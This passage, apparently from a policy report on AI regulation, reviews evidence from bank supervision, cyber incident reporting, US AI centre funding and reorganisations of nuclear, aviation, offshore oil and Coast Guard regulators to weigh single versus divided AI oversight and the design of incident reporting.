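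The study found that the gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A failure rate one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between states, was associated with a gap about 40% wider. In states with lenient examiners, banks also repaid less of the government's rescue money after the financial crisis, and the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks at larger discounts.

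It is hard to tell whether leniency caused bank failures, because a local recession could cause both. Agarwal and colleagues found that state officials do become more lenient in bad times. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. Weak growth in house prices also widened the gap, but by less. State officials apparently hesitated to act against banks that provided local jobs and loans.

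The evidence on individual banks is somewhat better. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to become "problem banks" later. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. The result held after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings and for general disagreement about it. But a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, and the same examiners assign those ratings. A bank with unusually strict federal examiners might therefore enter the category more easily without being in worse health.

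The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) says only that inconsistency may make regulation less effective, whereas the 2013 manuscript said that it does. The weaker claim is the right one, because the study provides strong evidence that two agencies can apply one rule differently but much weaker evidence that the difference caused banks to fail.

The result on unemployment is probably the most useful for AI. A state where developers employ many people has a similar reason to go easy on them, especially when the industry is struggling. A national regulator may have the same problem if its government counts on AI companies for growth. The study therefore supports having at least one examiner who isn't responsible for the industry's prosperity, which isn't the same as favoring federal over state authority.

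The banking data also offer limited evidence on whether agencies with several missions regulate badly. The Federal Reserve also sets monetary policy, and the FDIC has to pay depositors when a bank fails, but both were stricter than the state departments. The FDIC had a financial reason to be strict, but the Federal Reserve, which does not pay those claims, accounted for an even larger share of the downgrades among its own banks. These results suggest that the content of an agency's other tasks matters more than their number, although federal and state examiners differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of combined missions.

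### Banks that change regulator

A bank can change its main federal regulator by changing its charter or leaving the Federal Reserve System. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) counted 2,298 such changes between 1977 and 2003. About 11% of banks changed regulators at least once.

Rosen used these changes to test two views of competition between regulators. If agencies attract banks by tolerating unsafe practices, banks that switch should fail more often. If agencies specialise, and a bank can move to the one that best understands its business, its returns should rise without more failures. In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen (2003) had already found signs of another benefit, that banks can escape examiners who resist any change that would make more work for them.

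The 2005 results support the second view, but only for part of the period. Rosen left out switches connected with mergers, which disturb a bank's accounts for several years, and compared the remaining banks with similar ones that did not switch. Among banks that switched from 1992 onwards, the return on assets rose by 0.21 percentage points, about a fifth of the average return, between the year before the switch and five years after it. Banks that switched earlier showed no such gain. In both periods, banks held less capital relative to their assets after switching, which normally makes a bank riskier.

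Rosen gives more weight to actual failures. Of the banks that switched regulators, 1.46% failed within five years, compared with the 1.82% predicted from their accounts at the time of the switch. For switches between 1992 and 2001, the actual rate was 0.17% and the predicted rate 0.30%. There were only about a thousand switches in those years, so no more than about two banks failed when about three were expected to. Those numbers are too small to show much about safety, and the data end before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which would have exposed hidden risks.

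*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that about a third of national banks rated 3 got a better rating at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with about two thirds if they changed it. For state banks, the figures were about a third for those that kept their charter and about half for those that changed it. Switching may not explain the difference, because regulators are supposed to turn away unsound banks and may have accepted only those that were already recovering.

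Rezende dealt with this by using supervisory fees, which give banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their health. The fees depend mainly on a bank's size and change abruptly at certain sizes. New York's fee in 2012, for example, rose sharply when a bank reached $50 million in assets. Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid under each charter if banks differed only in size, and used these amounts to predict which banks would switch. With this method, too, switching improved ratings in both directions, from national to state charters and from state to national. If one type of regulator were simply softer, ratings would not be expected to improve in both directions, so Rezende suspects that agencies rate newcomers more generously than banks they already supervise.

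Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This can be consistent with Rosen's result, because Rosen compared the failures of banks that switched with what their accounts predicted, while Rezende compared them with what their ratings implied. Both results would follow if switching improved a bank's rating without changing its risk. In that case, the main harm was that ratings became less reliable for everyone who depended on them. A frontier developer that could choose its assessor might similarly make safety certificates less reliable, even if its models became no more dangerous.

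Agencies funded by fees have a motive to be lenient with the firms that pay them, because those firms may switch to another regulator. Rosen reports that the national bank regulator lost 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter after a merger in 1995. When the bank's successor moved back to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. A fee-funded AI regulator could be even more vulnerable because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies paid equal fees and one left, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Taxpayer funding, or fees that a developer must pay whichever agency supervises it, would remove this motive.

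### Costs to companies

The bank studies concern how strictly agencies enforce rules, but the companies usually complain about cost. *Regulatory Fragmentation*, by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, provides the broadest evidence on cost. It measures fragmentation among federal agencies using the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues ran the text from 1994 to 2019 through an algorithm that sorts documents into 100 topics by which words tend to occur together. They then estimated how much each topic mattered to each company. A company scores high if the topics that affect it involve many agencies.

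In a simplified version of such a score, each topic is rated by the chance that two rules picked at random come from different agencies. A topic on which one agency issues every rule scores 0, and a topic on which four agencies each issue a quarter of the rules scores 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. A company with 60% of its exposure in the first topic and 40% in the second would score 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. If the four agencies merged, the company's score would fall to zero even if every rule stayed in place. Volkova publishes the scores alongside separate measures of how much regulation applies to each company and how varied its concerns are, so other researchers can distinguish the burden of many regulators from the burden of many rules.

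Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies with more fragmented oversight had higher costs and lower productivity, profits and growth. Fewer new companies entered industries with more fragmented oversight, and small companies were more likely to leave them. According to *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, a summary of the research by Drexel's LeBow business school, companies with more fragmented oversight also hired more people, presumably to deal with the requirements.

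Two agencies can burden a company with duplicate or incompatible requirements. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found effects from both, but attribute more of the damage to inconsistency. This is plausible, since a company can copy an answer from one form to another, while resolving a conflict between rules takes lawyers and sometimes a redesign. For AI incidents, a common definition and reporting form could therefore remove much of the cost even if the number of agencies stayed the same.

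The study provides less evidence on whether fragmentation is worth its cost, because company accounts record what a second regulator costs but omit the accidents it prevents. The scores also depend on published rules and notices, so they may miss an agency that supervises mainly through visits and telephone calls. They cover only companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, so a privately held developer that files none would not appear. A business's riskiness may both attract more regulators and raise its costs, so cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the bank rotation. The finding on small companies is a concern for start-ups and independent safety assessors, but it probably matters less to the largest developers, which can afford compliance departments.

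### Reporting duties for cyber incidents

The US government has measured fragmentation more simply, by counting requirements. The earlier figure of at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents comes from a 2023 review by the Department of Homeland Security. The count is good evidence of overlap, but it does not measure how much work the overlap causes, because no company faces all 45 requirements and some may face only one.

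To convert the count into hours of work, the government would need to know how many reports a typical incident requires and how long each takes. For example, if an incident required five reports of 20 hours each, the work would total 100 hours. If the agencies instead accepted one common 20-hour report with a two-hour supplement for each agency, the total would fall to 30 hours. The time saved matters most in the first days, when the engineers who can explain the incident are also trying to end it.

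In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies that run essential services to report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency. The requirement depends on a rule defining which incidents count. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

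The law gave one agency the job of writing the rule, but that clear authority was evidently not enough to produce a definition quickly. Fragmentation may still have contributed to the delay, because a new rule has to fit alongside dozens of existing ones, each administered by an agency. One could estimate how much it contributed by comparing the time the agency spent negotiating with other agencies with the time it spent answering objections from industry.

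California avoided a similar wait for AI by writing its four types of critical safety incident into the statute, so the duty to report could begin without a further rule. However, a bad definition stays in force until the legislature corrects it. A legislature could combine the two methods by enacting a provisional definition and letting an agency amend it.

### Money and staff for AI oversight

These duties achieve little without staff to carry them out. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A pending bill would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre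 would need.

If a specialist costs roughly $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for large-scale computing. At that rate, the 100-person safety unit that the chairs of the EU's code wanted would cost about $30 million a year. European salaries may be lower, but CAISI's budget would still fall well short of what the chairs thought necessary for a comparable job.

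Meanwhile, demands on CAISI are growing. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan points out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. She adds that government evaluators would need access to the models, up-to-date methods and staff as skilled as the developers'.

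If 30 of CAISI's 33 specialists worked in six teams of five, and each evaluation took a team three months, the centre could complete 24 evaluations a year. That would be enough for 20 new models if they arrived evenly. But developers often release models close together. If eight arrived in the same quarter, two would reach the market without an evaluation, and no team would be free to investigate an incident. An agency needs spare staff in normal times to respond to emergencies, so its capacity should allow for the worst quarter rather than the average one.

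However, headcount may not be the best measure of capacity. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state banking departments with more resources gave ratings closer to the federal standard. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a detectable difference. Ratings were closer to the federal standard in states that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or where a larger share of examiners had over five years' experience. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* describes the role of resources more cautiously, as an explanation that holds "to some extent".

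Budgets may still matter. Federal agencies considered a state department's budget and accreditation when deciding whether to accept its examinations in place of their own, so the study mostly compares departments that had already met some minimum. It cannot show what happens below that minimum, where a new AI agency may well be. It does suggest that once an agency can do its basic work, keeping experienced people may matter more than adding new ones. If so, the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, from CAISI in mid-2026 are a more serious setback than the loss of two staff members would imply.

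The study also complicates the usual worry about staff who leave for industry. Agarwal and colleagues collected the online CVs of former state examiners and found that states were more lenient where fewer examiners had moved to jobs in finance. A difference of one standard deviation in such moves was associated with a difference of about 25% in leniency. If examiners had been going easy on banks in the hope of a job, states with more of these moves should have been the more lenient ones. The researchers suggest that banks hire the best examiners, so frequent moves indicate a capable department. Frequent moves may also reflect a local economy with many finance jobs, and people who post their CVs online are not a random sample. The result still counts against long bans on working for developers after government service, which might discourage the best candidates from joining.

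### Separating fragmentation from other causes

Low capacity could result from fragmentation, but also from small budgets, higher private-sector pay or politicians who do not want a strong regulator. These causes call for different remedies. Merging agencies would do little for a government that has hardly any specialists, and six agencies would waste part of a larger budget if they each built the same evaluation tools.

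Suppose a government needs 100 AI specialists across all its agencies. It has funded 50 posts and filled 30, and a third of the work those 30 people do repeats work done elsewhere in government. It then has the useful work of only 20 specialists and is short of 80. Of that shortfall, 50 comes from unfunded posts, 20 from vacancies and 10 from duplicated work.

| Cause | Share of the shortage | Records that would reveal it |
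|---|---|---|
| Posts without funding | 50 | The staff each agency requested, compared with the posts the legislature paid for |
| Candidates who chose better-paid jobs | 15 | Offers refused, reasons for leaving, and salaries in the jobs people took instead |
| Limits on hiring | 5 | Funded posts that an agency was not allowed to fill |
| Duplicated work | 10 | Hours spent on tests, tools and reports that another agency had already produced |

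In this invented case, ending all duplication would cover only an eighth of the shortage. Real governments' figures could be very different. A national audit office could collect most of the records in the table within a few months, but it would have to count people by skill, since an agency may describe lawyers, policy advisers and engineers alike as AI staff.

The available evidence suggests that money and political choice constrain CAISI more than fragmentation does. Its budget is small for the work Congress and the industry want it to do, and the pending bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it may hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte also proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, because the right number was not yet clear. Some lawmakers seem unsure what the work will cost, so a low figure is not always a deliberate attempt to keep the regulator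 weak. Private-sector pay very likely matters as well, but its effect would appear in refused offers and resignations, which budget figures do not include.

Fragmentation could also reduce capacity indirectly, in a way the table wouldn't show. If several agencies share responsibility for AI, a legislator can refuse to fund any one of them by arguing that another already does the job. The 50 unfunded posts might then be partly a result of fragmentation, although the accounts would show them as a budget problem. Staff records from a single year aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

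A study like the one on bank examiners could measure the effects of dividing AI oversight. If a government moved some AI tasks from several agencies to one on a fixed date and kept total funding the same, researchers could compare vacancies and evaluation times before and after the move, using tasks that stayed where they were as the comparison group. The reforms that governments pass tend to change too much at once for this. The CAISI bill, for example, would change the centre's name, legal standing and funding together, so researchers would struggle to attribute a later improvement in its work to any one of them. They could separate the effects of funding and reorganisation much more easily if the two changes happened in different years.

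## How safety regulators were reorganised after disasters in other industries

The bank studies measure how examiners behave from one visit to the next. Histories of safety regulators cover whole agencies over decades and include details that the statistics omit, such as who knew about a danger beforehand and what they did about it. Governments have both split and merged agencies. The United States divided its nuclear and offshore oil agencies and moved its accident investigators out of the transport department. Japan merged its nuclear regulators after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the US combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001.

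The table shows who held four powers before each change. Prosecutors handled crimes in all five cases.

| Industry and year of change | Received reports | Investigated | Stopped operations | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1975 | Atomic Energy Commission | Same | Same | Same |
| US aviation, 1975 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | NTSB, attached to the transport department | FAA | FAA |
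| US shipping and marine pollution, 2003 | Coast Guard, in the transport department | Same | Same | Same |
| US offshore oil, 2010–11 | Minerals Management Service | Same, sometimes with the Coast Guard | Minerals Management Service | Same |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Industry ministry, through its safety agency | Same | Same | Same |

In every row except aviation, a single agency or ministry held nearly all the powers. These cases mostly show failures under undivided authority, so they provide less evidence about divided authority than they first appear to.

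### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics could cite experts from the commission's own laboratories, who testified at long public hearings that they doubted emergency cooling systems would keep a reactor's core from melting if it lost water.

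In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors, while a research agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion. Congress was trying to remove the conflict between these two goals, a problem described in formal models of agencies, rather than responding to a reactor disaster.

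The NRC was willing to shut down reactors. On 13 March 1979, it ordered five to close because of an error in the calculations of how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Fifteen days later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, almost the same sequence of events began at Davis-Besse in Ohio, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the operators noticed the open valve in time, and no harm followed. An NRC inspector and an engineer at the manufacturer each warned that the next such event could be worse, but neither warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

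John Kemeny's presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported in October 1979 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was preoccupied with licensing and had no systematic way of learning from operating experience. It also found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, which is unsurprising because the NRC had inherited its staff from that agency. Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator, but President Carter and Congress kept the five and gave their chair more authority.

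Three Mile Island is good evidence that separating regulation from promotion isn't enough, but it does not show that the separation did harm. The missing step was simply to compare reports from different plants and tell other operators what the reports had in common. In 1979 the NRC set up an office to do this, and the nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. An AI regulator that collected reports of near misses but had no analysts to compare them would be in the same position as the NRC after Davis-Besse.

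### An investigator independent of the regulator

American aviation had a similar warning in June 1972, when the rear cargo door of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 blew out over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The crew landed safely. The NTSB investigated and recommended changes to the door and the floor. The FAA could have made these changes compulsory, but its head informally agreed to let the manufacturer deal with the door on its own. In March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

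The NTSB already reached its own findings, but it depended on the transport department for administrative support. Congress made it fully independent from April 1975, reasoning that an investigator must be free to criticise any agency whose rules or inspections contributed to an accident. The reform did not address the failure in the DC-10 case, where the investigators had correctly identified the danger but the regulator had chosen a weak response.

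The NTSB is independent, but it can only advise the FAA. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, it recommended fire detection and suppression systems in such holds, but the FAA declined to require them. In 1996, a cargo fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed 110 people. The FAA then changed its rules, and Congress removed promoting air travel from the agency's legal duties.

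Independence does help investigators get companies to cooperate. Wei and Heim argue that companies are willing to take part in NTSB investigations because the agency has no regulatory power, is insulated from politics, and admits outside experts and parties, who gain access to information about the accident. But admitting parties also means that a manufacturer that may soon face lawsuits helps investigate its own aircraft. RAND, a research institute, warned of this conflict of interest in a review the NTSB commissioned at the end of the 1990s, and also found that the agency's staff were overstretched. The conflict would be worse in AI, where the developer's engineers may be the only people who can interpret a model's logs. An AI investigation body would need enough specialists of its own to check what those engineers told it.

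The law also helps keep investigation separate from punishment. People suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's report on the cause of an accident as evidence, although they can use facts that its investigators collected. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. An AI law could use a similar rule, since it may be unclear at first whether a criminal used a model to carry out a break-in or the model acted on its own. The law would need to specify who decides on the handover and ensure that the investigation body keeps its access to the evidence afterwards.

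### Offshore oil regulators, divided and reunited

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

The Department of the Interior, which the service was part of, reorganised it within a month and finished dividing it in October 2011. One office now collected revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulated safety. According to *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, operators had to report incidents to BSEE. Its district staff investigated injuries and fires, and a panel of specialists investigated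 deaths and blowouts.

For a violation that posed no immediate danger, BSEE issued a warning and usually allowed 14 days for a repair. If the danger was immediate, it could shut down one piece of equipment, or the whole facility if isolating the equipment would not be safe. It could also impose fines. An emergency order for AI could also work in stages, with a regulator disabling a model's access to outside computers before withdrawing the model altogether.

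In December 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general found that the department's policies did not require investigators to plan an investigation, document evidence or check the quality of their work. In 2016, GAO found that the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) still relied on those old procedures. BSEE had announced a rule to strengthen its investigations in 2012 but dropped the plan in 2013. It had also hired a consultant twice, first to assess its oversight and then to design enforcement tools, but had used neither product. It still had no written criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so operators could not predict how it would treat them.

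The bureau also reversed one of its reforms. A review after the spill had concluded that oil and gas development might have been put ahead of protecting the environment, so BSEE had its environmental inspectors report to a division chief at headquarters instead of to regional managers. In February 2015, it put them back under the regional managers, and GAO found no risk analysis in its plans. A legislature that looked only at the division between bureaus would have missed this change, because it happened within one bureau.

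BSEE had three directors in its first years, and each began a new restructuring. Frank Rusco of GAO described the result in an interview as a "perpetual churn of restructuring", although he thought that the regional staff did their work well. According to *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, an article in the trade publication 10/12 Industry Report, the bureau later met all of GAO's criteria for the restructuring, after more than 180 separate actions. That took about a decade from the spill. The criteria cover things such as leadership, plans and monitoring, so meeting them shows that the bureau is better managed, but not necessarily that drilling is safer.

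On 10 July 2026, the Interior Secretary reunited the leasing and safety bureaus. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus shared a mission but had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff. Revenue collection remains separate to avoid a conflict of interest. The order plays down any conflict between leasing and safety on the grounds that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the way the old service was organised.

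That is a weak argument for the merger. A safety regulator exists to catch companies' operational failures, so an accident caused by a company is little evidence of whether its regulator was well organised. In 2010, the department's own safety board had identified the emphasis on development as a possible problem. The cost argument is more plausible, since the two bureaus already had offices in the same places and, according to the department, shared much of their workforce.

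*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the old regulatory system had cautioned against recombining the bureaus. Two days before the order, senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). The merger's effect will be hard to measure. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported in April that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees and that the new one faced budget cuts. If inspections deteriorate, either the staff losses or the merger could be the cause.

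### Japan's single nuclear authority

Before 2011, Japan's power reactors were regulated by the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the agency's work, and the science ministry oversaw research reactors. The commission could not give orders to companies and relied on much of the same information as the agency, so it fell short of the second check that theorists of redundancy recommend. China's railway ministry had a more direct conflict of interest than the Japanese agency, because it both ran the trains and regulated them until 2013.

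The regulators had received warnings. In 2000, a former contractor reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) had concealed damage at a reactor. Officials took two years to establish the facts and disclosed his identity to the company. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's inquiry into Fukushima found that Tepco and the agency had known since 2006 that a high enough tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. A tsunami did so on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco.

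In September 2012, the government replaced the agency and the commission with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under five independent commissioners. Unlike the previous regulators, the new authority could apply its latest standards to old reactors. It used this power in March 2020, when a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities.

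An International Atomic Energy Agency team that reviewed Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2016 praised its independence and openness but wanted better inspections and more technical competence. A later case showed that information can still fail to reach the people in charge, even within a single agency. In September 2020, Tepco told the authority's secretariat that an employee had entered the control room of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant with a colleague's identity card. The commissioners did not hear about it until January 2021. After further security failures came to light, they barred Tepco from moving nuclear fuel at the plant and lifted the ban only in December 2023.

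Japan's nuclear reform, which advocates of a single AI regulator could cite, both merged the regulators and took them out of the ministry that promoted the industry. The move out of the ministry is the more likely reason for the new authority's toughness, because the inquiry's main charge was collusion and the old agency had been reluctant to use its powers. Merging several bodies into one AI regulator inside a ministry of technology and growth would therefore omit the change that probably mattered more.

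### The Coast Guard in the Department of Homeland Security

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, in what was then the largest US government reorganisation for half a century. President George W. Bush had first opposed the department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that he did so partly to avoid being on the losing side in Congress, but mainly because the merger served domestic aims unrelated to security. Agencies received new security duties without the promise of larger budgets, so they had to take staff and money from their older work, including environmental protection and safety.

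Cohen and colleagues show that officials and legislators understood the threat to older duties, but they leave open how far the White House planned to weaken those duties. For the design of an AI regulator, the effect matters more than the motive, and the best evidence on the effect comes from the Coast Guard, the department's largest agency. After the merger, the Coast Guard kept all its powers to prevent and investigate oil spills, inspect ships and enforce fishing laws, but it still had to find the ships, aircraft and staff to use them.

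*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that the hours US Coast Guard boats, ships and aircraft spent protecting marine life fell by a third after the September 11 attacks. Hours spent on marine safety fell by 43%, and hours spent preventing pollution fell by 64%. Between 2001 and 2005, the Coast Guard's annual spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million to under $150 million.

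It is hard to blame the merger for these figures, because they compare the year from April 2002 to March 2003 with the year before, and the Coast Guard joined the department only at the end of that period. Cuéllar says that the fall began before the move and argues that the new structure then made the new priorities harder to reverse. His paper also describes a similar decline without a merger, which suggests that new duties without new resources can be enough to weaken an agency's safety work. Between 1969 and 1998, the share of licensed gun dealers that federal inspectors checked fell from 54.7% to 4.8%, as their bureau took on more criminal investigations without a matching increase in staff.

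The Department of Homeland Security's own auditors provide evidence against a lasting drain on the Coast Guard's non-security missions. Stulginsky (2006) testified to Congress for the department's inspector general that hours on these missions had fallen in 2002 but had returned to within 3% of their earlier level by 2005. By 2011, they were about 10% above that level, although security hours were still 91% above their own earlier level, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012).

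However, the 2006 figures left out marine safety and pollution prevention, the two duties with the steepest reported falls. Stulginsky explained that people do most of that work without boats or aircraft. If so, hours of boat and aircraft use were a poor measure of it for both critics and defenders of the merger. Part of the recovery in 2005 also came from Hurricane Katrina, when over a third of the Coast Guard's aircraft went to the Gulf Coast for rescue work. The auditors did not verify the Coast Guard's data in either year.

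Some of the critics' figures should also be treated with caution. Cuéllar cites a newspaper report that security hours had risen by 1,200% by 2005. The inspector general reported that other missions fell from 62% of all hours to 39%, while the number of hours spent on them stayed close to its old level. This implies that security hours rose by roughly 150%. The larger figure may describe port security alone, which started from a very low base.

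Cohen and colleagues are probably right that the new duties put pressure on the old ones. The evidence of a large initial fall is fairly good, but the evidence that the merger itself caused it, or that it lasted, is much weaker. Congress anticipated the danger, so the law forbade the Secretary to reduce the Coast Guard's missions substantially and required a yearly review by the inspector general, which is why figures for later years exist. A law that moves AI staff from a bank or medicines regulator into a central agency could protect the old work in the same way, but it should specify the staff that must remain, because the meaning of "substantially" is very open to dispute.

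Merging agencies also leaves oversight divided among legislative committees. Welder and Kwon point out in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* that congressional oversight of the department was still fractured 20 years later, although the official commission on the 2001 attacks had recommended consolidating it. A single AI regulator could likewise have to answer to separate committees on commerce, security, banking and health, each with its own view of which incidents deserve attention.

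### Who should receive incident reports

In both the Davis-Besse and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cases, a report arrived but the right people did not learn of it. Wei and Heim studied the design of reporting systems more directly, using nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by its designers' choices on seven dimensions.

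| Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Senders and receivers | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders and governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, people's exposure to it, a near miss, or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or required by law |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
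| Action after the report | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, or regulatory action |

The goal of an incident reporting system affects most other choices about its design. If the goal is accountability, the law usually requires companies to report to a regulator and identify themselves. If the goal is learning, reports often go to an agency that cannot punish anyone, such as NASA, which receives aviation safety reports. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

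Regulators have an advantage when a company doesn't want to report an incident, because they can require it to. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the companies became more careful. In another study, manufacturers with a legal duty to report filed an estimated 90% of the reports in the main US database on faulty medical products. A voluntary system would presumably have received far fewer reports.

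An agency without regulatory powers is easier to trust and may also be more willing to hear about incidents. Wei and Heim note that a regulator can have a reason not to invite reports, since a rise in recorded incidents may make it look incompetent. The staff of a new AI regulator would feel this pressure strongly if its budget depended on showing that incidents were falling.

Reports of serious harm could therefore go to the regulator under a legal duty, and reports of near misses to a separate body that protects the people who send them. American aviation works roughly like this, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. The protection needs limits, however. NASA's aviation reporting scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and an AI scheme should not promise confidentiality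 to a developer reporting a model that is still out of control. The body receiving the reports would need a duty to pass on any continuing danger at once.

Several reporting channels can also reveal more incidents than one. Researchers estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's records. Most reports came through a single system, but Wei and Heim report that air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7%. Few consumers report problems to regulators. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. An AI regulator that relied on the public would hear of few incidents, so companies that build products on a frontier model should probably have to pass serious complaints on to its developer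 and to the regulator.

The failure of the railway copy is one reason to doubt that aviation's system would transfer to AI, but there are others. Wei and Heim observe that some of aviation's voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which most AI companies lack. They also warn that fear of lawsuits can lead companies to write less down. This would be particularly harmful for AI, because investigators have no wreckage to inspect if records are missing.

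The study does not assess whether reporting systems are worth their cost. It covers only American systems and excludes security incidents, so it provides little guidance on stolen model weights. Publishing the details of a security weakness can help the next attacker, so the usual advice to share lessons widely is less suitable for such cases.

### What case histories cannot show

Most of these reorganisations are well known because they followed disasters, after which inquiries looked for faults in the regulator and found them. Agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry without a disaster received no comparable inquiry, so these histories cannot show how often combining the two roles leads to one. Wei and Heim's sample of nine industries has nearly the opposite bias because they chose industries with robust reporting systems, although it includes failures such as the railway scheme.

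Disasters are also too rare for us to measure whether a reform has reduced them. Suppose a type of disaster happens once in 20 years on average, and a reform halves the rate. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 61% without the reform and 78% with it, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the reform had worked. Near misses would provide more data, but a good reform often makes people more willing to report them, so a higher count can mean either that danger has increased or that people are reporting more of the near misses that occur.

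Governments usually change many things after a disaster. After Three Mile Island, the NRC chair gained more power, but American reactors also got better-trained operators, an industry inspection body and higher legal penalties. The US tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers after Deepwater Horizon, as the Department of the Interior emphasises. Japan shut down all its reactors for long periods after Fukushima, which reduced the risk of an accident whatever its new regulator did. None of these cases isolates the effect of moving an agency from one part of government to another.

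The physical differences between these industries and AI matter just as much. The Department of the Interior oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carries out over 12,000 inspections a year, about nine per structure. Each structure has a known location and purpose, and the meaning of an order to shut it down is clear. Aircraft move, but they have registration numbers and owners, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of a given type.

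A frontier model that runs only on its developer's computers is in some ways easier to stop than an aircraft type, since one company can switch it off everywhere, but a single order to do so would affect every industry that depends on it. A model whose weights someone has copied is harder to stop, because there may be no list of who is running it or where. The histories of regulators in other industries offer useful guidance on handling reports, independence and staff, but very little on enforcing a stop order against copies that the regulator cannot find.

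## Regulating private developers compared with regulating state-owned industries

Tepco was a private company when its reactors melted down, and the Japanese government took control of it the following year. In National Affairs' *Can the government regulate itself?*, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in 1977 that government ownership usually makes regulation harder, even though a government can give orders to a company it owns. Their essay considers what happens when one public agency has to change the behaviour of another.

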